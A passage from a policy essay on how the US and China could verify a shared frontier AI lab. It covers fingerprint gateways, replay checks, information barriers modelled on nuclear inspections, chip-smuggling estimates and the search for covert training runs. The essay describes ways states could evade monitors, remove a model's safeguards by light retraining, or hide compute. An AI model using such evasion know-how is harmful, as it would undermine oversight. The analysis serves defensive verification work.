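Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple, public design, perhaps developing it together, and supervise its manufacture. Each side could scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. By the same sampling formula as before, if someone had altered 10% of a large batch, taking 30 devices apart would have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered device. A single altered device would probably escape detection, so the system should not depend on any one device working as designed.

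Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway in which each government would use its own chip instead of a shared one, so neither would have to trust the other's. A glass splitter with no electronics divides the light in an optical fibre and sends a copy of the signal to each side. In a Nevada data centre, a Chinese processor could calculate the fingerprints while an American processor checked that only correct fingerprints left the building.

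The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the spare fields, and a side that chose them alone could use them to send a message. Each side's machine therefore picks a list of random bits and seals it with a fingerprint before seeing the other's list. The machines then reveal the lists and compare them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. As long as one side's machine chose at random, the other side cannot predict or control the result.

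A replay machine is harder to trust than a gateway because it has to hold the model and run complicated software. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster with divided control. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the computers so that they could trust the results. The lab would control the outer room and everything that left it, to prevent the inspectors from carrying the model away. This division of control does not settle how much the inspectors could learn inside the room.

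### How much of this works today

No government has used the whole chain, and its parts are at different stages of development. Chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes need permission more than new technology. Current sensors have worked on single chips in laboratories. The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated a version that handled about 39 million bits a second, while one ordinary cable at the edge of a data centre can carry 100 billion. They note that existing devices perform some of the gateway's tasks at the cable's speed, and they expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

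Work on replay is further along. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

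Companies already sell chips with a security feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a successful demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for checks on commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

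Researchers have disagreed somewhat about how long the rest will take. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment.

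Who does the research matters just as much for a joint lab. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people discussed how to verify AI treaties. The participants concluded that China had essentially no research community on the subject. If Americans and Europeans develop all the equipment, Chinese officials will have good reason to distrust it.

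Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, calls for tamper-evident records of which model a company ran and what it did, and argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold them. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews presumably belong to the first group, cryptographic records to the second, and monitoring equipment in data centres to the third.

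Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. They also consider how the two sides could develop verification methods that both would trust. Their paper gives officials in both countries a common set of terms, though it is not an agreement between governments.

The best evidence would come from a trial in which American and Chinese engineers built a small cluster together, then took turns hiding training jobs on it while the other team searched. They should count false accusations as well as missed jobs, because the partners would soon abandon a system that wrongly implicated an honest partner every week. If each team could still hide a useful training run after the other had seen all its earlier methods, the technology would not be ready for a treaty.

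### What joint ownership makes easier

Most of this research assumes that a state has little access to the building it wants to check. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, and a joint lab would give both partners that access every day.

The partners could also design the site for verification by routing every cable through one gateway, installing sensors as they build each rack, and comparing the finished building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. They could require repeatable arithmetic from the start, which is easier than rewriting the software later. Chinese engineers could watch the machines while inspectors record normal power use, which would make it much harder to slip in the minute and a half of training that defeated Kimpson's detector.

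Both partners would own the common base model, so the replay machine would not have to hide the model's weights from either of them. That removes one of the main obstacles to replay between rivals.

These advantages do not extend to copies that the partners take home, because a power sensor or replay machine at the lab would not detect a partner running or retraining its copy elsewhere. Training the original model might require 100,000 chips, but 16 H100s have enough memory to hold a copy with a trillion weights at one byte each. A partner could also retrain its copy lightly, perhaps to remove the safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 100 million tokens would require about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 26 hours on those 16 chips.

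Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a model in use. MIRI's *Summary* of their work suggests it may be possible if the weights stay in a small number of secure data centres. The partners could agree to that, but each data centre would need its own chip counts, sensors, gateway and replays. If Washington insisted on running the model at a military base, either it would have to admit Chinese inspectors or Beijing would have to accept not knowing what the model was doing there.

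## Can inspectors see enough without learning secrets?

A government that keeps inspectors out of a military base may be hiding a violation or protecting other secrets there. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this ambiguity is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. An agreement has to give each side enough access to catch cheating, but the same access can show an enemy what to attack.

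Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to restart them once sanctions ended. His officials still kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hold a weapons laboratory. Anyone who searched them would learn how to get past his guards, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

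### Too little access and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another has to decide whether to trust it. Giving inspectors more access raises the chance of detecting a violation, and that chance has to reach a minimum that depends on how tempting cheating is. More access also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. Past a certain point, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.

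The access needed to deter cheating can be more than the inspected state can safely allow. Suppose spies and satellites alone would catch a cheat 20% of the time, complete access would catch every cheat, and the chance rises evenly in between. At a level of access *x*, from 0 to 1, the chance of detection is 0.2 + 0.8*x*. If the gain from undetected cheating is nine times the loss from exposure, detection must be at least 90% likely to deter it, so *x* must be at least 0.875. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 units to the inspecting state, and that the secrets it would learn through complete access would be worth 20 units in a war. It will keep the agreement only while 20*x* is no more than 10, so *x* cannot exceed 0.5, and no level of access satisfies both governments.

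The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the host can risk | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | No |
| The gain from cheating only equals the loss | 38% | 50% | Yes |
| Equipment hides half the secrets | 88% | 100% | Yes |
| Spies and satellites alone catch 90% of cheats | 0% | 50% | Yes |

The last row resembles the naval treaties between the world wars. Battleships took years to build, and spies could count them in the dockyards, so the great powers limited them without inspections. The powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, which a government could expand quickly with conscripts and civilian factories. Inspectors could have watched for such an expansion, but the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would also discover how depleted its stocks of war material were.

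Coe and Vaynman conclude that if access revealed nothing except compliance, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could open everything without giving away secrets. This is encouraging for designers of equipment that hides secrets, but the result assumes that monitoring never wrongly flags an honest state. Power sensors and replay checks will sometimes raise false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

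### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. The ban needed inspectors because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist.

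Suppose instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a nuclear test, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would give them a 4% chance of finding the test, and seven a 10% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 37% with three visits and 68% with seven. The right number of visits therefore depended on whether Washington feared a single test or a long series, and on how much spying Moscow thought four more visits would allow.

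The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where both countries went on testing for more than 25 years.

Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, made worse by AI itself. As software gets better at finding a forbidden training run in a lab's records, it also gets better at extracting secrets from them. Even regular reports of total chip use might show how often a lab runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Inspectors could also store the records and search them years later with a stronger model. A cautious host would therefore hand over less. This would leave more doubt, which opponents of the agreement would use to demand more access.

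### What the partners would still hide

A joint lab reduces this problem because the partners share ownership of the training methods and the base model. A Chinese scientist who reads the training code in Nevada learns only what Beijing is entitled to know. Sharing also reduces the gain from cheating inside the lab, so inspectors would need less access to deter it.

The national versions would still be secret. It would be much easier for American engineers to find inputs that make the Chinese version malfunction if they had its weights than if they could only use it through a chat window. But without some access to it, they could not tell whether anyone had removed its safeguards.

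Military use is even harder to inspect because, as with Saddam's palaces, the best evidence is in the same place as the most damaging secrets. A log of a model's work at an air base might show whether officers had broken the partners' rules, but it would also show which targets they were studying.

The flaws that tests uncover would be sensitive too. If both countries run systems built on the same base model, a report on how to make that model ignore its instructions is also a guide to attacking those systems. The government that learned of a flaw first could fix its own version without telling the other. The lab could prevent this by sending every finding to both governments at the same time.

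An outside agency would have a harder choice, because publishing everything is the best protection against collusion between the partners but would also reveal the flaws to criminals. Security researchers who find a fault in commercial software usually tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Similarly, the agency could announce at once that a serious flaw exists, give the details only to the partners, and publish them at the deadline even if the partners had not repaired the flaw.

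### A green light instead of a measurement

Arms inspectors have faced this problem with missiles and warheads. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans later proposed a sensor at a single missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

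This is an early form of information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer while hiding the secret data behind it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a more elaborate one under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. They wanted the IAEA to check plutonium from dismantled warheads while its shape and composition were still secret, because converting it to an ordinary form first could take decades. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains that they considered every possible method of measurement, and that each could have revealed weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

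They therefore put the detectors and a computer inside a sealed enclosure. One detector counts neutrons that arrive together, and another measures the energies of gamma rays, which differ between isotopes. From these readings, the computer works out the properties of the plutonium and compares them with published thresholds. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, lists three properties: the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and its mass. The inspectors learn only whether the object passes. If anyone opens the enclosure, a security circuit disables the system.

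Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can change the question. Suppose they know only that an object contains between 0 and 10 kg of plutonium, and they can ask whether the mass is above any threshold they choose. They could halve the range with each answer, and after ten answers they would know the mass to within 10 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance.

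Inspectors also have to worry that the host country has rigged the machine to give false results, since the host builds it and certifies that it leaks nothing. Shea called authentication, the work of ruling out such tampering, the agency's most challenging task. The parties planned to give inspectors plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail. These would expose a machine that passed everything, but not one with a hidden switch for faking results. The governments dropped the initiative as political conditions changed, but scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

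Britain and Norway tried a simpler barrier in a field exercise that June, with their roles swapped (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Their jointly designed box showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red light if it did not, then erased its data. It used ordinary electronic parts, and inspectors could ask the host to replace a component, then take the original away to examine it.

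Much of the exercise concerned simpler precautions. The hosts took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the inspectors' notes. The inspectors put glitter in the adhesive on each seal and photographed its random pattern, so that nobody could swap the seal unnoticed. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

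Both teams ended the exercise confident that they had met their obligations. The inspectors could follow a container through the whole process, but they could not prove that it had held a real bomb at the start. A dishonest host could have dismantled a decoy containing the right material and kept the bomb. Britain and Norway called this the initialisation problem and left it unsolved.

### Putting a model behind a barrier

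A joint lab could use a similar barrier to check a national version. Engineers from both countries would load the weights into a sealed computer and run an agreed set of tests, and inspectors would see only the number of failures. Initialisation would be easier than with a bomb, because a fingerprint of the weights identifies a model exactly. Inspectors would still need some access to a military base to confirm that its computers were running the model with that fingerprint.

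A barrier also hides the evidence needed to find a faulty test. Singapore's testers corrected their mathematics score after reading the model's answers, and OpenAI's staff discovered their grader's bias the same way. Both would probably have missed these errors if they had seen only the totals. Barriers work best for questions with definite answers, such as whether a model still refuses a fixed list of requests. They work poorly for finding out why a model behaved strangely, because that may require scientists from both countries to read the same transcripts.

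### Inspectors in the centrifuge halls

Nuclear inspectors also enter secret plants in person. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The countries that had them wanted to keep the designs secret. Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, especially over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

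Six countries with centrifuge technology started the Hexapartite project in November 1980, together with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. After two and a half years of study, they chose what Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* calls "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls.

Inspectors do much of their work outside the centrifuge halls, where they measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant. Those measurements could miss an operator who brought in undeclared uranium and rearranged the pipes to enrich it further, so inspectors may also enter the halls without warning a limited number of times a year. The operator has about two hours to admit them, which is long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to put the pipes back. Inspectors follow an agreed route, look for changes in the pipework and can check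 the uranium inside it with radiation detectors. Closed casings hide the centrifuges' moving parts.

The participants also wanted every country with the technology to follow the same rules, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. Uniform rules made the intrusion easier to accept because no company had to reveal more than its competitors did.

Two hours' notice would be far too long to catch a hidden training run, because an operator could stop it in seconds. But unannounced visits could catch things that take time to move, such as undeclared racks of chips or a cable that bypasses the gateway. Keeping the visits brief and on a fixed route would limit what inspectors learned. The precedent is a weaker guide to trust between rivals, because the six countries involved (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany)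 were all friendly.

### What Khan took home

By the time the six countries agreed on these rules, Abdul Qadeer Khan had already taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1974 Khan helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge and spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors.

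Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. He used them to build a plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

All three of Urenco's owners wanted to keep the designs from other countries, but a translator at a contractor could still get hold of them. A joint AI lab would have its own contractors, and each government would have to rely partly on the other's background checks. The main danger might be that a third country would steal from the less careful partner.

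The partners would often have no need to steal from each other. Goldstein and Salib want Chinese and American researchers to learn from one another, and a scientist who goes home after two years will remember which ideas worked and which didn't. A search at the gate cannot prevent that. Pakistan needed years to turn Khan's designs into working machines, whereas engineers could immediately start testing a better training method on chips they already had. MAGIC would bar former staff from similar projects, but a government running a covert project would have no reason to enforce the ban.

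### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also learn from a model without seeing its weights or meeting the people who built it. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models in this way.

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. A country whose companies distil a rival's models gets some of the benefit of the rival's research without sharing anything in return, so it has less reason to join a shared lab.

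Inside the lab, distilling the common model would be pointless because both partners would have its weights. The dispute would return when one partner tested the other's national version. As calculated earlier, testers need about three million clean trials to show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million. In January 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models with only about 800,000 training examples prepared using its model R1. Inspectors who took home every answer from a thorough test might therefore have enough material to copy some of the model's skills. To prevent this, inspectors could leave the answers behind the barrier and take home only the counts.

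### Which research rivals could share

Governments that find a joint lab too revealing could still work together on some research. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety work by the risks of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
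| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. A partner working on verification methods might learn too much about the other's hardware or build in a back door to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying outsiders to find faults. Infrastructure gets the highest risk ratings because a partner could use a shared computing cluster for its own purposes or tamper with it.

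They also cite a Cold War case in which sharing clearly made sense. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about warheads.

A lab that shared everything would include the two riskiest areas, as well as the development of frontier systems, which Bucknall and colleagues do not rate. It would also change what the ratings mean. Goldstein and Salib want their plan to advance AI and help the rival keep up, so for them the first two columns describe benefits. An official who wants to preserve an American lead would see them as reasons to reject the lab. Whether or not officials share the plan's goals, they would have to worry about the last two columns, because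 co-owning a model does not make it safe to expose a military network or to run software that the other side may have altered.

The ratings are preliminary judgements and depend on how the partners organise the work. Shared infrastructure, for example, would give a partner more opportunities for misuse, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it would also make misuse easier to notice.

### Measuring what an inspection reveals

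Daley reports that researchers have measured how much information leaks in six narrow verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. Nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

American and Chinese engineers could test this in a mock data centre. The hosts would hide some training jobs and invent 20 secrets, each with two equally likely answers, such as whether a particular cluster worked for the army. One visiting team would use the inspection data to look for the hidden jobs, and another would use it to guess the secrets. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50, so a score that high would be strong evidence of a leak. The countries would then swap roles, as Britain and Norway did.

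The organisers could repeat the trial with higher and lower levels of access to see whether any level revealed the hidden jobs but not the secrets. They should also keep the data and let newer AI systems search it a year later. If the second team's score rose from 11 to 17, governments would know that records they had considered harmless could soon become dangerous.

The governments would still have to decide how much secret information they would risk exposing for a given chance of catching a cheat, as they did in 1963. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions before governments used them in a comprehensive test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for that, so Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing that begin before either government commits to a position. If every inspection good enough to find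 a hidden job also exposed military secrets, the partners would have to keep the lab's models out of military sites or accept that they could not verify what happened there.

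## Could secret work outside the lab be found?

Even if inspectors could check every chip in the joint lab and at every declared military base, each partner would still wonder what the other was doing elsewhere. A shared lab would reduce the pressure to race only while each government believed that the other had no more advanced AI work hidden.

Inspectors at the lab know where to look, and the lab can give them positive evidence, such as a training record that matches the finished model. A state with no covert project has no comparable evidence to offer. It can open every building its partner suspects, but the partner can still suspect that the work is happening somewhere else.

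Suppose American officials put the chance of a hidden Chinese project at 20%, and their search would find one 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. Officials who fear losing military dominance may consider that too high.

### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs. Five of them need no permission from the suspected state.

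| Method | What it might reveal | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground or pump the heat into a lake |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Put the data centre inside a power station |
| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites need | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
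| Whistleblowers | What a site is really for | Keep the team small and secretive |

Three more methods, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need the state's consent. The remaining two methods rely on special chips that would report their own location or raise an alarm when used for forbidden work.

Wasil and colleagues wanted researchers to test such a system by having people try to beat it, and chip smuggling has since been close to such a test.

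### Following the chips

A state can hide a building more easily than the origin of its chips, because few factories make them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research group, could therefore use customs records to estimate where the chips went. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

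Customs records can also expose smuggling when two countries record the same trade differently. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This method depended on Chinese customs officials recording the imports, and a government hiding a military project could tell them not to.

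Counting chips on site has worked less consistently. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In another case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect it, but their job was to check that the equipment was properly installed.

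Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Public allegations cover fewer than 300,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes journalists and investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling.

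A more recent figure is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres and not just the chips.

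The smugglers were hiding these chips from American export officials, not from the Chinese government, so China could declare most of them if it joined an agreement in good faith. If it meant to cheat, it would already have a large stock of chips that are not recorded in sales data as being in China.

A covert project might rent chips instead of buying them, and sales records don't show who is using a chip. Epoch AI's estimate excludes computers abroad that Chinese customers rent. American rules generally allowed such rentals when the estimate was published in April.

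Chinese-made chips never pass through Taiwan, so only inspectors in Chinese factories could count them reliably. China's output is still fairly small. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the chips Huawei produces have about a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of those Nvidia produces.

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for mutual inspection, auditors from both countries would work in the chip factories. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made under audit would account for 85% of it after two years. But the auditors would not find anything a state had hidden before they arrived.

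### Power, people and surprise visits

Large AI sites are conspicuous. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the biggest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. A site with 75,000 similar chips would need about 110 megawatts, which is less than many aluminium smelters use and about a ten-thousandth of China's average electricity use, so national statistics would not reveal it. Analysts would have to suspect a particular site and then measure its power use or heat.

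They would also have to know what the site was for. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments became more suspicious in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. But they learned the programme's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

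Governments could reward people who report secret work. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties for financial crimes. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A government could stop its engineers from contacting foreign officials, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. These would work best at declared labs, because inspectors would not know who works on a covert project.

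Inspectors could still notice when researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Unless an agreement required AI companies to publish, a similar silence would be weaker evidence of a hidden project, because they already keep much of their work secret.

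If intelligence pointed to an undeclared site, inspectors would need the right to visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one may expose a spy, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. A joint lab's partners might be just as reluctant, so their agreement could set a small annual quota of visits that required no accusation.

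### What could a state do with 1.5% of the chips?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the records of chipmakers and their customers. The 99% cited earlier referred to compute in data centres that states could declare. A state might not declare them all, and Friedman objects that the supposedly trustless plan still requires each side to trust the other's initial declarations.

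The 98.5% figure is plausible for the United States but optimistic for China. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If investigators found all of that, they would still have to find 95% of the rest to reach 98.5% overall. Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the total, so investigators would have to find at least half of them even if they found everything else.

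Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% target to China's own chips, which makes it much harder to meet. About a third of those chips were smuggled, so to meet it, American investigators could miss only about one in 22 smuggled chips.

The danger from the remaining 1.5% depends on the size of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts it at around 20 million H100-equivalents, close to the end-of-2025 stock implied by the smuggling estimate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would be about 50 million H100-equivalents in December 2026, and 1.5% would be 750,000.

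Suppose one state controls all of these and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or 40% of full speed. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would take

10<sup>27</sup> / (750,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days.

With the older stock of 20 million, the state would have 300,000 chips and need 96 days. Either project could finish between two annual inspections.

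A hidden stock of 750,000 H100-equivalents would also be larger than what some leading developers were using a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million. But developers need compute for much more than the final training run. If experiments used three times as much compute as that run, the whole project would take about five months.

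A single state would be unlikely to control every missing chip. The table divides the missing chips in other ways, using shares of the world's compute, and adds a case in which China hides all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025.

| Who has the hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One state has the full 1.5% | 750,000 | 39 days |
| The United States hides 1.5% of its own | 540,000 | 54 days |
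| China hides 1.5% of its own | 75,000 | 386 days |
| China hides all its smuggled chips | 660,000 | 44 days |

If both countries hid the same percentage, the United States would have about seven times as many hidden chips as China. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask for a limit on the number of missing chips rather than the percentage. American negotiators would worry more about the last row, where their investigators would have to find 89% of the 660,000 hidden chips to reduce the number to 75,000.

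### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The AI Futures Project is less worried by these numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a covert project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

The two estimates are compatible because 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would probably not be enough for superintelligence. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that an extremely advanced system in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, took 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is a guess about a fictional system, but it is a useful illustration. One branch of *AI 2040* gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would need more than six years for a run that large, so a decade is believable once experiments are included.

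It becomes less believable if algorithms improve quickly. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate cited earlier, a project that adopted each improvement as it appeared would finish the same run in just under two years. Its rivals would also have less time to find it. If spies had a 20% chance of finding it each year, they would have about a 76% chance during the longer run but only 34% during the shorter one.

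Plan A would therefore slow work on algorithms and rely mainly on more chips for progress. A covert project can copy a published method but would have to build its own data centre. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a small hidden team would discover little by itself and benefit less from what others published. This is only one person's estimate, but it matters for judging how long a hidden team would take.

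Eventually, even a well-run chip-tracking system would miss projects that could reach today's frontier. If training became three times as efficient each year for five years, 1,000 H100s could then match a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in about four months, using as much power as 1,250 households. The joint lab might be far ahead by then, but the hidden model would still be dangerous if it could help someone make a pathogen.

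A state could also divide its chips among many sites, but training runs over ordinary internet connections are still much smaller than frontier runs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

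But a government could, without recruiting the public, split 75,000 chips among 50 warehouses and connect them with its own fibre-optic cables. Each warehouse would need a little over two megawatts, so satellites and power records would probably not reveal it. The training would run more slowly, and the extra sites would need more staff, who might reveal the project. Dividing the chips would not help the state evade sales records, which cover chips wherever they are housed.

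### What the lab's scientists would know

A joint lab's scientists could help interpret this evidence. They would know how much compute a new ability usually takes and which networking equipment a large training run needs, and they could judge whether an unfamiliar Chinese or American model was better than their own. They would also know most of the leading researchers in both countries, and would notice if 50 of them went home within a few months and stopped answering messages.

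The 1946 consultants claimed this advantage for inspectors who did the work themselves, but scientists can judge a rival's model only if they see it, and a covert project would release nothing. The scientists would still need customs officials and spies to find evidence of it.

Some of the same scientists could help their own government cheat, because what they remembered would let a covert team skip many expensive experiments. If the partners could take the base model's weights home, the team could also skip most of the training. With 75,000 hidden chips, training a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model from scratch would take 386 days, while improving an existing one with a tenth as much additional training would take 39. Keeping the weights inside the lab would remove this head start, but the scientists could still share what they remembered.

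Goldstein and Salib argue that a covert project would be pointless if the shared lab were the best in the world. A lab with five million H100-equivalents could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in six days, while the 75,000 hidden chips would take more than a year. The cheating state would also need hidden chips to run the finished model, and its rival could run many more copies of the lab's model.

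But the lab would not always work at full speed. If it held a new model back for six months of safety tests, a state with 750,000 hidden chips could train a similar one and start using it first. A few hundred copies might be enough for a damaging cyberattack. The more careful the lab was, the more tempting this would be, and the better its detection of secret work would need to be.

A joint lab would probably make covert projects easier to recognise, and it would reduce states' incentive to start them, though not remove it, as long as the lab stayed well ahead. The partners could reduce the risk further by keeping the weights in the lab and putting most of their chips there, but they would still have to look for chips held elsewhere.

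### Looking for 200 chips

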